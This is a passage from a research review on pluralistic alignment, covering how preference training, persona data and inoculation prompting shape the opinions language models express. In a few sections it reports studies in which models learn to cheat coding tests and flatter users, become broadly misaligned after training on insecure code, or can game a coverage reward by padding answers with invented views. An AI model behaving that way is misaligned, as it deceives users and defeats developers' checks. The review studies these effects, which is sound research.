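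They trained the models to state an opinion first, marked by a special token for the degree of agreement, and then write a response that expresses it. The first part gives a probability for each opinion, and they compared these probabilities with the survey. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) for the base model Pythia-2.8B.

| Country | SFT | DPO after SFT | GDPO after SFT |
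|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

After SFT, the model's opinions were fairly close to the survey results, but DPO more than doubled the distance in every country. During DPO, the model increasingly favoured the preferred response when it expressed the most common opinion, but increasingly favoured the rejected response when the preferred one expressed the least common opinion. The theory predicts this for pooled preferences, and here it appeared in models that wrote opinions on real survey questions.

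The last column is their own method, group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), which separates the choice of opinion from the quality of the writing:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\,p(y \mid b, x),$$

where *x* is the question, *b* an opinion and *y* the response. One part of the training objective matches the probabilities of the opinions to the survey. The other applies DPO to the responses with the opinion already in the context, so a pair that favours "very bad job" no longer contradicts one that favours "somewhat good job". When they trained with each part alone, the first greatly reduced the distance from the survey and the second did not. The main benefit therefore comes from training directly on the survey's proportions, much as Suh and colleagues did with SFT.

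The distances also describe only the opinion the model states at the start. GPT-4o judged that the response contained that opinion in 58 percent of cases for the US model trained with GDPO, compared with 47 percent for SFT and DPO. The responses alone might therefore show a different split of opinion from the one in the table. Each country had its own model. The data also contained many rewordings of each question, so the test may have included questions the model had already seen in other words.

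One of their examples looks like a blended stance. When asked how well the European Union was responding to climate change, a 774-million-parameter model trained with DPO answered "about right", which wasn't among the survey's options. Among the survey's respondents, 56 percent had said "somewhat good job" and 24 percent "somewhat bad job". One answer from a model this small can't show that DPO tends to blend stances, but the distances in the table would not show whether it does.

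GDPO needs a label for the opinion behind each response, but some newer methods try to preserve disagreement without labels. *MixDPO* (2026) replaces DPO's fixed *β* with a learned distribution, so that strong and weak preferences can have different effects. The width of the distribution indicates how varied the preferences in a dataset are, but it doesn't identify who disagrees. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) estimates the share of people in each group from pooled comparisons and trains the model to match those shares. It describes the estimation problem as ill-conditioned and selects one structured solution. Pooled comparisons alone can't uniquely determine the shares, because populations with different first choices can produce the same comparisons.

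Another approach is to train on one person at a time. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) does this with real political survey answers. The model writes a short rationale and picks an option, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the option matches that person's answer. This keeps each person's views separate, but it requires real answers from everyone the developer wants to represent.

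### One model that adapts to the persona

A single model can serve many personas if the prompt tells it enough about the person. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, used ordinary preference data, in which most people had preferred one response to the other. They had a large Llama model infer what kind of person might prefer each response, then used DPO to train a smaller one with these personas in the prompt. For personas inferred from the rejected responses, who have less common needs, this model personalised its answers 66 percent better on average than one trained with DPO but without personas. Most of these needs concern the kind of help people want, such as short answers or practical detail, so a model could meet them without taking a different moral position.

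Singh and colleagues' method, FSPO, identifies the person through their earlier choices. Each training prompt begins with several pairs of responses and which response a persona preferred in each, followed by a new question. They created more than a million synthetic preferences and trained Llama 3.2 3B to predict which response the same persona would prefer. In the largest of their three tasks, general questions from 1,500 personas, a judge model rated the trained model's responses as better suited to the persona than the untrained model's 82.6 percent of the time.

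Training the model to also write a description of the user before answering raised the figure to 90.3 percent. The untrained model scored 90.9 percent when given the persona's true description. Training had therefore taught the model to work out who the user was, since it could already follow a description without training.

Singh and colleagues found that the data needed both varied responses and consistent personas. Short descriptions often didn't determine a preference. When GPT-4o judged the same pair repeatedly as the same persona, the average entropy of its choices was 0.64 nats, about what a two-to-one split would give. They had GPT-4o add details to the descriptions until its choices became stable, which reduced the entropy to 0.13 nats, about what a 97-to-3 split would give. They also regenerated data when personas disagreed too much, so that the model could apply what it learned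 from one persona to others. Regenerating the data may help with personalisation, but on a divisive moral question it could remove the disagreement that the data was meant to contain.

Real people also preferred the trained model's responses. Fifty of them answered a few preference questions and then compared responses to 11 new questions. They chose the FSPO model's response over the untrained model's 68 percent of the time, and over that of a model trained with SFT on varied viewpoints 72 percent of the time. This is good evidence that preferences learned from invented people can carry over to real ones. But Singh and colleagues tested requests for recommendations on subjects such as travel, and deliberately avoided questions about values in case personalisation amplified users' biases.

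Results on value-laden conversations are weaker. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) had a model infer a persona for each PRISM user from that user's real choices between responses. They then trained reward models with and without the personas. The table shows how often each reward model predicted test users' held-out choices, on pairs selected because automated judges disagreed about them.

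| Reward model | Without personas | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.7% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5% | 64.0% |

All the differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1.7 points. For models without this training, adding personas and examples of past choices to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 2.6 points. But for the largest model, the examples alone raised it by 3.4 points, so the personas may have contributed little. A reward model trained on many users' choices was more accurate than any of these prompted models, and adding personas did not measurably improve it.

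Methods that learn directly from a user's past choices did no better on this test. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), which learns a group's preferences from a few examples, beat the best alternatives by 7.1 percent on the survey answers of 22 US groups and by 8.4 percent on those of 14 countries. On the PRISM test, it predicted only 55 to 56 percent of choices. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) instead trains one reward model with many outputs, each a different interpretation of the same preference data, and uses one to five of a user's choices to decide how much weight each output gets. With five choices, this improved accuracy by 20 percent across 32 personalisation tasks. The method depends on the outputs having learned different preferences, so reweighting them will help little if the persona data contains little real disagreement.

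## Training a model to set out several views in one answer

Most of the training methods so far teach a model to give one person's answer at a time. A user who asks such a model who should look after an elderly parent gets one view, however many personas the developer used. Overton pluralism requires a model to set out several views in one answer. Ordinary chat assistants already do this to some extent, so special training is worthwhile only if it improves on them.

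### What ordinary assistant training does

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that turning a base model into an assistant moves the variety found across many samples into one longer answer. They compared the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with its chat version on 434 short yes-or-no questions about disputed subjects, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is.

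They sampled five answers to each question from each model. On the yes-or-no questions, the average word overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, where 1 means identical vocabulary. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's gave both, consistently from sample to sample. In the elderly-care example, this would be a change from the sampling model to something like the listing model.

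Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had lost useful information. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat answer covered. Base answers whose content was missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, so the researchers conclude that little evidence suggests the chat model suppresses useful information.

That conclusion is weak for rare views. If a base model gives a view 10 percent of the time, five samples will all miss it 59 percent of the time. The samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.5. In the elderly-care example, that would reduce a one-token answer's share from 10 percent to about 2 percent, and five samples would then all miss it about 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 also judged helpfulness, so a view it rated unhelpful could disappear without counting as a loss.

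The yes-or-no questions are also an easy test, because an answer has only two sides to cover. One argument for stricter gun control and one against would count as covering both sides, although OvertonBench found six views on that question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues consider such questions unrealistic and unsuitable for a benchmark. In their study, eight assistants covered on average only about two in five of the views people held, so ordinary training leaves much room for improvement.

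Lake and colleagues tested only English questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they set aside subjective questions where the answer depends on a person's identity. They found that the base model could write answers much like the chat model's without further training. The most successful prompts contained examples of the chat model's answers and a summary of the answer to be imitated. The summary contains most of the answer's content, so this is an easy test. Still, the result suggests that answering with several views is partly a format that a base model can already follow, and that assistant training makes it the default.

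### Separate models and a summary

One way to get more views into an answer is to keep them in separate models. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, fine-tuned six copies of Mistral 7B on text from different communities, consisting of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. A main model, which needs no further training, uses these community models differently for each kind of pluralism:

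- For Overton pluralism, every community model comments on the question, and the main model summarises the comments in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, the main model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and answers with that comment in its prompt.
- For distributional pluralism, the main model reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each answer option. Software then averages these distributions, weighting each community by its share of the population.

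The table shows results with chat versions of Llama 2 as the main model. Coverage is the share of the values listed for a moral situation that the answer expresses, as judged by an entailment model, which checks whether one sentence follows from another. In the steering test, the model judges whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. The last test measures the distance between the model's probabilities and national survey results, so lower is better.

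| Main model | Coverage: alone / with community models | Steering accuracy: alone / with | Jensen-Shannon distance: alone / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.8% / 15.0% | 37.2% / 48.3% | 0.328 / 0.299 |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.1% / 29.4% | 21.0% / 52.2% | 0.322 / 0.286 |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.3% / 36.3% | 30.5% / 63.8% | 0.359 / 0.292 |

The community models helped in every case except coverage with the smallest main model, which may have been too weak to summarise well. Some of the steering gains reflect a poor starting point, because two of the models on their own did worse than random guessing among the three options, which would be right a third of the time. With ChatGPT as the main model, accuracy was 60.0 percent alone, 65.9 percent with a prompt asking it to consider the value, and 73.0 percent with the community models.

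Even the best result in the table covers less than two-fifths of the listed values. But measured coverage depends heavily on which entailment model is used to check it. For ChatGPT with the community models, coverage was 29 percent with one checker and 55 percent with another.

Keeping the models separate lets a developer add a model for a missing group without retraining the others. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on descriptions of Asian culture, the distance from survey answers in Japan and India fell by an average of 5.2 percent. Adding an African model reduced it by 6.7 percent for Nigeria and Kenya. In both cases, results for unrelated communities stayed about the same.

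Even a view with its own community model can get lost in the summary. On average, the final answer reflected only 51.2 percent of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences contained material not found in any of the comments.

The choice of communities matters as well. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on moral situations about health. For six of seven main models, the answers covered fewer values with the community models than without them. With Gemma 7B, coverage fell from 38.6 to 22.2 percent. Community models trained on political news and social media may have little to add about medical decisions, and their comments may replace what the main model would have written.

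Zhong and colleagues replaced the community models with personas. For each situation, a language model generates six personas with different core values, ethical frameworks and roles, such as a public health official who wants to reduce harm across the population. A model comments as each persona, and the main model summarises the comments as before. This raised coverage above the main model's own level in five of the seven cases, without fine-tuning.

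Invented personas probably did about as well as six specially trained models on the original coverage test from *Modular Pluralism*. Using Llama 2 13B, Zhong and colleagues report 30.0 percent coverage for their own method and 22.2 percent for their rerun of *Modular Pluralism*. Feng and colleagues had reported 29.4 percent for that system with a Llama 2 13B main model, so nearly all of the lead comes from the lower score in the rerun.

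### Example lists written by GPT-4

To train a model to list several views by itself, a developer needs examples of good lists. Each persona's answer gives only one view, so the developer would have to group the answers by position and combine them into a single response before training.

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built ValuePrism, the dataset behind the coverage test above, by asking GPT-4 to list all the values relevant to a situation, without using personas. They started with 31,000 short situations that people had submitted to Delphi, an online demonstration of machine moral judgement. GPT-4 wrote about seven relevant values, rights or duties for each situation, 218,000 in all. It explained each one and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it or depending on context.

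People reviewed a tenth of the data, and all three reviewers approved 91 percent of the entries. When asked for anything GPT-4 had missed, they made a suggestion only 0.35 percent of the time. That low rate is weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because approving a view on the page is much easier than thinking of an absent one. Sorensen and colleagues also asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether they agreed with entries for 100 situations, and found no significant differences between groups. This result doesn't show that GPT-4 had included what each group would have said unprompted.

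Training on these lists produced a model, Kaleido, that writes good ones. It generates 100 candidate entries for a situation, then removes those that are irrelevant or repetitive. Crowdworkers rated the lists from its three largest versions as more accurate and more complete than GPT-4's own, although they also tended to prefer versions that listed more entries.

However, an answer can mention several values without setting out the opposing positions people hold. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, the entries include honesty, which counts against the lie, and the friend's well-being, which counts in its favour. One person can care about both and still have to choose. An answer about elderly care could mention family duty, the parent's independence and fairness to taxpayers without saying that some people want the state to pay.

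### Rewarding a model for coverage

In the most direct attempt to train for Overton pluralism, Fu and colleagues turned ValuePrism into a reward. Their method, OP-GRPO, works as follows:

1. Rewrite each entry as a sentence that begins "In the perspective of", then names the value and gives its explanation.
2. Remove repetitions. Software flags similar sentences, and Qwen3-14B votes three times on whether each pair means the same thing. More than half of the situations contained at least one repeat.
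3. Drop situations with only one or two views left. Where three or four remain, have Qwen3-14B write more and have people check them. This leaves 30,781 situations with at least five views each.
4. Train a small similarity model to recognise when two sentences express the same view.
5. Use SFT to teach the model a format, with a list of views followed by a readable summary. The 16,000 examples come from Qwen3-14B.
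6. Apply GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, to 12,000 situations.

In the last step, an answer can earn up to 1.5 points of reward for covering the reference views, up to 0.3 for keeping its own views distinct from one another, and up to 0.2 for following the format. Coverage is scored with the one-to-one matching, so one view cannot count twice.

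Suppose a situation has five reference views and the model lists four distinct ones in the right format, three of which match. Its coverage is 0.6, which earns 1.2 points, and its total is 1.7. If the fourth view also matched, coverage would be 0.8, which earns the full 1.5 points and brings the total to the maximum of 2.0. The model therefore gains nothing from including the fifth view, which might be the one that few people hold.

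The next table compares the trained models with the same models when a prompt asks them to discuss the subject from multiple perspectives. The trained models received a simpler prompt that didn't ask for several views. The ValuePrism score is the average probability, as a percentage, that the answer expresses a reference view, as estimated by an entailment model. The OvertonBench scores run from 0 to 1.

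| System | ValuePrism: prompted | ValuePrism: trained | OvertonBench: prompted | OvertonBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 34.0 | | 0.421 | |
| *Modular Pluralism*, with Qwen3 14B | 39.2 | | 0.389 | |
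| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | | 0.441 | |

On ValuePrism, the training raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 27.2 to 46.7, above that of GPT-5.4, a far more capable model. Longer answers don't seem to explain the gain, since the trained model's summaries averaged 327 tokens, compared with 784 for *Modular Pluralism* and 897 for GPT-OSS. However, the 327-token average leaves out the list that the trained model writes before its summary.

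The score depended heavily on the quality of the reward. On situations with five reference views, the same model scored 54.6 with the full method but 39.4 when one reference could match several sentences. With that simpler matching and an untrained similarity model, it scored 30.1, below the 33.2 it reached through prompting alone. The SFT stage by itself is therefore unlikely to explain the gain. Removing the points for distinct views hardly changed coverage, but answers kept getting longer throughout training. Giving those points as much weight as coverage reduced the score to 43.7.

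### Whether the coverage is real

Fu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with two other entailment models. The table shows the scores for Qwen2.5 3B on situations with five and ten reference views.

| Entailment model | Five views: prompted / trained / *Modular Pluralism* | Ten views: prompted / trained / *Modular Pluralism* |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 33.2 / 54.6 / 42.7 | 24.6 / 42.3 / 37.2 |
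| RoBERTa | 24.4 / 43.1 / 31.4 | 17.2 / 25.8 / 26.0 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 50.0 / 71.6 / 60.3 | 44.3 / 48.9 / 43.0 |

Training beat prompting every time, but the size of the gain varied, from 4.6 to 17.7 points on ten-view situations. With RoBERTa, the trained model did no better than *Modular Pluralism*. The same trained model's scores for five views also ranged from 43 to 72, so a score of 46.7 doesn't mean that it covers 46.7 percent of views. Training also beat prompting in Chinese, scoring 59.1 compared with 36.8 for five views, and scores barely changed across three styles of prompt.

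None of these checks removes the main reason to doubt the ValuePrism scores, which is that the reward closely resembles the test. Both compare the answer with sentences from the same dataset, nearly all written by GPT-4. The trained models had thousands of chances to learn which kinds of entry GPT-4 tends to list, such as "Right to privacy" or "Duty to self-care". The prompt for the other models instead gave historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints as examples. GPT-5.4 could follow that prompt perfectly, write about history and technology, and still score poorly.

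OvertonBench is a better test of whether the skill carries over, because its reference views come from people and its questions were not in the training data. All four trained models still beat their prompted versions, but by much less than on ValuePrism. Qwen2.5 3B's improvement fell from 72 percent to 10 percent. That is an increase of 0.033, equivalent to covering every view on two more of the 60 questions. Qwen3 8B kept more of its gain, improving by 27 percent. GPT-5.4 scored highest without any of this training.

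The two tests also rank the untrained models differently. When prompted, Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest ValuePrism score of the four small models but the highest OvertonBench score. Listing the considerations GPT-4 would list and covering the opinions Americans hold seem to be different skills. *Modular Pluralism* scores between the trained models on OvertonBench, so these results, like those of the experiments with countries, don't settle whether one model or several is better.

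Fu and colleagues also changed what OvertonBench measures. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash read a person's written opinion and judge whether the response contained at least one clear perspective that matched it, instead of asking people whether they felt represented. They made the change because the original automated prompt tended to favour answers that took one side. The new question is reasonable for a response that lists several views, but someone can find their view in the list and still feel that it was presented unfairly. The scores therefore can't be compared with the human ratings from the original study, and it is also uncertain how reliably Gemini judges the new question.

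The reward doesn't penalise a model for listing views that nobody holds. In the worked example above, the answer could add five invented views and keep its 1.7 points, as long as they were distinct and in the right format. A published sample answer shows how this might look. For the situation of playing video games when there is no work to do, which has five reference views, the trained model listed ten, including a right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society. With one-to-one matching, at most five of the ten can match, so the list's validity is at most 0.5. Some of the others may be reasonable views that GPT-4 left out, but the test can't distinguish those from invented ones.

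Naming a view is also much easier than arguing for it. The training examples give each view a single sentence, so a model can score well without being able to argue for a view in a way its supporters would accept. *POW* (2025), which used indirect tasks to draw out models' political stances, found that most models seemed unable or unwilling to express authoritarian-left or liberal-right positions. A model could still include such a position in a list without being able or willing to argue for it. A researcher could test for this by asking the trained model to defend each view it had listed and having people who hold that view rate the defense.

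Models may not separate the views correctly. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested models on counting the distinct opinions in a text and matching statements to them. The models overestimated the number of viewpoints and misread concessions, where a writer grants the other side a point before rejecting its position. If the models that score coverage make the same mistakes, an answer that mentions state care only to dismiss it could count as covering that view.

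*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* shows that coverage can also fall when a prompt reveals the user's belief. Fu and colleagues tried a friendly request, a request for arguments for and against, and a short instruction, but none of these states a belief. A developer could add prompts that reveal the user's belief to the training and keep the same reward, so that the model would be rewarded for listing the other views even when the user has taken a side.

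The reward also gives every reference view equal weight. With the 70/20/10 split on elderly care, an answer that presents the three views as equally popular would get the same reward as one that states the correct shares. Teaching the model these shares would require survey data in the examples and a reward based partly on whether the stated shares are correct.

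## The answer without a persona, and the effect of later training

People who ask a chatbot who should look after an elderly parent rarely include a persona, so they get the model's default answer. In theory, SFT on persona-labelled data doesn't determine that answer. Experiments with many personas don't show how training affects it either, because CultureSPA, FSPO and similar projects tested their models with a country, a persona or a user's past choices in the prompt. The default answers of PLURAL's country models did change, but each model was trained on data from only one country.

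The closest evidence comes from more general work on habits learned with a fixed prompt. Researchers train a model on examples of a habit that all begin with the same prompt, then remove the prompt after training and see whether the habit remains.

### What a label in the training prompt does

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, wanted to train a model on data with an unwanted trait without making the trait its default. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Before each problem they put the system prompt (a developer's instruction that comes before the user's message) "You always speak in Spanish." When they later sent the model ordinary chat requests without this instruction, it almost never replied in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training instruction mentioned capitals instead,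 the model replied in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

The proposed explanation is that SFT changes a model most when the model gives the training examples low probability. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes a Spanish answer likely, so training has little error to correct and does little to change the model's answers elsewhere. A test with deliberately insecure code supports this explanation. An instruction that mentioned errors in the code prevented wider bad behaviour, but a very similar instruction without that mention did not.

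A persona's name can have the same effect once the model associates it with a behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer in capitals as Alice, in Spanish as Bob and in ordinary English as a helpful assistant. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Labelling these examples "You are Bob" kept Spanish out of the model's default answers about as well as the explicit instruction did, but labelling them "You are Alice" was less effective at keeping out capitals.

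If opinions behave like languages, the more predictable a persona label makes a view, the less that view should carry over into the default answer. The label "a campaigner for lower taxes" makes the answer "the parent should pay" easy to predict. "A 58-year-old nurse in a small town" could hold any of the three views, so her label does little to predict her answer, and more of her view may carry over into the default. Views from thin demographic personas would then carry over the most. Nobody has yet tested this with opinions, and Tan and colleagues studied only SFT, so it may not hold for preference training.

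A label also doesn't confine a trait completely. Tan and colleagues could still bring out the suppressed traits with other prompts, including a coding prompt that had never appeared in training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a model trained on risky advice under special labels. The model scored 0.21 for misaligned behaviour with an ordinary prompt, and between 0.38 and 0.51 with prompts that mentioned a "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode, although none of these prompts contained the invented word that marked the training examples. A persona-trained model might similarly give a nurse's opinion when a user only mentions being a nurse.

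### Which personas spread

Some labels confine a behaviour much better than others. To find out why, Zhao, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models for *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), using two starting models, 15 system prompts and four behaviours: mentioning goblins, flattering the user, cheating on coding tests and reasoning briefly. Each model learned one behaviour under one prompt. The researchers then measured how much more often it showed the behaviour under that prompt than under the others.

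Behaviours spread furthest when the training prompt was close to the model's default persona. Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal activations under each prompt with those under no added prompt. The more the activations differed, the more the behaviour stayed within its training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Behaviours trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread broadly. Zhao and colleagues also cite a case at OpenAI in which rewarding creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona led a chatbot to mention goblins in unrelated conversations.

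They then changed the distance directly by training a model to respond under a playful prompt as it did by default, before teaching it to flatter users under that prompt. Flattery was then 5.6 points more common under the playful prompt than elsewhere, compared with 26.0 points without the first step. This makes it more likely that closeness to the default causes spreading and is not just a sign of it.

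The result suggests that personas in a training dataset could influence the model's default answers unequally. A courteous professional written by a chat model probably sounds more like the assistant than a blunt farmer does. If so, the professional's views would affect the default more, regardless of how many people share them. The result may not extend to persona data, though, because it concerns goblins and flattery rather than moral opinions, and each of these models learned from one prompt, whereas a persona dataset has hundreds or thousands.

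A developer who wants to keep the default could penalize changes to it during training. Zhao and colleagues tried a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference persona. In reinforcement learning, it reduced cheating from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent under every prompt they tested, and the model still became more accurate. A penalty like this would preserve any existing default, including one that always gives the majority view.

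### Deleting the label from some examples

The developer can instead try to choose the default answer by removing the persona from part of the data. An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows what might happen. Half of their training answers were entirely in Spanish and half entirely in French. They added the language instruction to only the Spanish half, only the French half, or neither, then tested the models without any instruction.

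| Half with the instruction | Language of the default answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | Spanish about 60% of the time, French about 40% |
| Spanish | French |
| French | Spanish |

The unlabelled half determined the default, even though the labelled half was just as large. So if a developer removes the persona from a random fifth of the elderly-care examples, those examples will still split 70/20/10. An ideal learner will reproduce that split by default and answer in character when the prompt names a persona. If the developer instead removes the persona only from examples that favour state care, the default will probably become "the state", although only 20 percent of all the answers favour it.

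A small unlabelled set may be enough. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used data in which most answers showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as French in capital letters. Only 5 percent showed the wanted trait alone. They paired these clean answers with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data. The other answers kept their label, a prompt asking for the unwanted trait. In all six combinations of model and trait, the unwanted trait then appeared less often under other prompts than when every example had the same label.

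They also found that putting answers with the unwanted trait among the neutral prompts made the trait appear much more often elsewhere, whereas putting clean answers under the label made little difference. A few persona answers that lose their label by accident could therefore affect the default more than many errors in the labelled data. Varied neutral prompts also worked better on average than a single one, which suggests that the persona-free questions should vary in format.

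Both experiments involved traits that a model either shows or doesn't. A developer who wants a 70/20/10 default needs the model to learn a proportion from the unlabelled examples, which is harder to do from a small set. With ten unlabelled answers to a question, there is a 35 percent chance that none gives the view held by one person in ten.

### Training on one moral theory

When the training data has no labels and only one point of view, the default can change on subjects that the data never covered. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, showed this with a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They wrote four sets of principles, which they called constitutions:

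- a consequentialist one, which judges actions by their results
- a deontological one, based on duties and on rules that hold whatever the results
- one based on virtue ethics, which stresses good character and judgement
- a subordinate one, which leaves the choice of goals to humans

A large model criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests according to one constitution at a time. For each constitution, three models were fine-tuned, each on 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful answers. The rewritten answers covered many kinds of harm for the first model, only harassment for the second, and only illegal acts for the third. The prompts did not name the theory behind the constitution.

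They then asked each model whether it would make statements about ethics such as "I have a duty to follow certain moral rules". The table gives the percentage of responses that agreed with each theory for the two constitutions that conflict most directly.

| Model | Agrees with deontology | Agrees with utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 63 | 61 |
| Consequentialist, many harms | 13 | 82 |
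| Consequentialist, harassment only | 32 | 84 |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 56 | 75 |
| Deontological, many harms | 63 | 16 |
| Deontological, harassment only | 96 | 35 |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 94 | 60 |

Training on five hundred answers about harassment was enough to move a model a long way towards one general theory of ethics. The constitutions mostly recommend refusing harmful requests, and every set of answers started from the same requests, so the difference between the trained models probably came from the reasons in the answers. Training on two personas who reach the same verdict for different reasons may therefore still move the model's default answers in different directions.

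The effect varied across models. The deontological model trained on many harms rejected utilitarianism much more often but agreed with deontology no more than before. Agreement with virtue ethics could hardly rise, since the original model already agreed with 93 percent of those statements. The subordinate models trained on a single kind of harm became more deferential, with agreement rising from 57 percent to 63 and 68 percent, but the one trained on many harms mostly hedged and agreed with only 33 percent.

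Del Pinal and colleagues discuss training a model on the answers from whichever theory worked best on each kind of harm, but they did not train one on a mixture of theories. They warn that doing so could produce an "ethical Frankenstein" with several half-formed personas. On a new question, such a model might switch theories between samples, settle on one theory, or combine them in every answer. For questions in the training data, the theory of SFT favours switching between samples, but it makes no prediction about other questions.

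Average agreement would be a poor way to find out. A model that answered half the time like the consequentialist harassment model and half the time like the deontological one would agree with deontology 64 percent of the time and with utilitarianism 60 percent, almost exactly like the model before any of this training. A proper test would present each statement to the mixed model many times and check whether the answers within a single conversation fit one theory.

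### What unrelated training does to personas

Developers often continue training after the persona-data stage, mostly on examples without a persona. This can change how a model answers in character. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. When they then added a system prompt with instructions to refuse, the model still accepted 26 percent of the requests, down from 100 percent, whereas the original model accepted none.

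Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, measured how later training affects the personas a model plays. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on something narrow and harmful, such as insecure code, to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3.5 397B on insecure code, and separate copies on secure code as a control. Each version then played 100 PersonaHub personas, rating each of the 30 items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from 0 to 5, ten times per persona. The items cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

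After training on insecure code, the spread between the personas' average ratings was 70 percent larger on average across the four models, although the word "collapse" suggests that the personas became more alike. The ratings also became more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 percent of its ratings before training, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. If two personas that would have given 3 and 4 now give 0 and 5, the gap between them has grown from 1 to 5, but the model can no longer express mild disagreement.

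The personas also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente define robustness as the inverse of the average standard deviation between a persona's repeated ratings of the same item. Robustness fell by 75 percent on average after training on insecure code, which corresponds to a standard deviation about four times as large. When repeated ratings differed, most differed by a single point after training on secure code, but between 49 and 74 percent differed by two points or more after training on insecure code.

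One model's activations varied somewhat less across personas after training on insecure code. Costa and Vicente gave the three versions of Qwen3 a thousand persona prompts and estimated how many independent directions the activations varied along. In the final layer, this number fell 10.5 percent after training on insecure code, about 7 points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the insecure version was only half a point worse than the secure one. This is weak evidence that the model became less able to represent different people in general.

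The secure-code results are more relevant to an ordinary developer. Training on secure code reduced robustness by 60 percent on average, so most of the instability didn't require harmful data. The Qwen models' free-form answers became much less coherent after this training, so the settings may have been unusually damaging. But GPT-4o stayed coherent and still became more extreme. With gentler settings, training two Qwen models on good medical advice reduced robustness by 26 percent. It also brought the personas' average ratings closer together, by 2 percent in one model and 13 percent in the other.

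Training on insecure code also changed the answers that models gave without a persona. The original models rated care and fairness above authority and purity. After the training, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rated all five moral foundations highly, and Qwen3 shifted less in the same direction. These new answers don't resemble those the original models gave when Costa and Vicente had them play cruel characters, which rated care and fairness low. None of the models had been through persona training, and the experiment included no human answers for comparison. It therefore shows that later training can disturb personas, but not whether it makes them less faithful to the people they describe.

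### Which stage loses the variety

The usual later stages are the ones that turn a model into an assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed a single model family through them. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute released the model after every stage of three different training routes:

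- Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct started from Think's SFT model, had a second round of SFT on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Variety here is the average distance in meaning between 16 answers sampled for the same prompt, measured on prompts from 15 tasks. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

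| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

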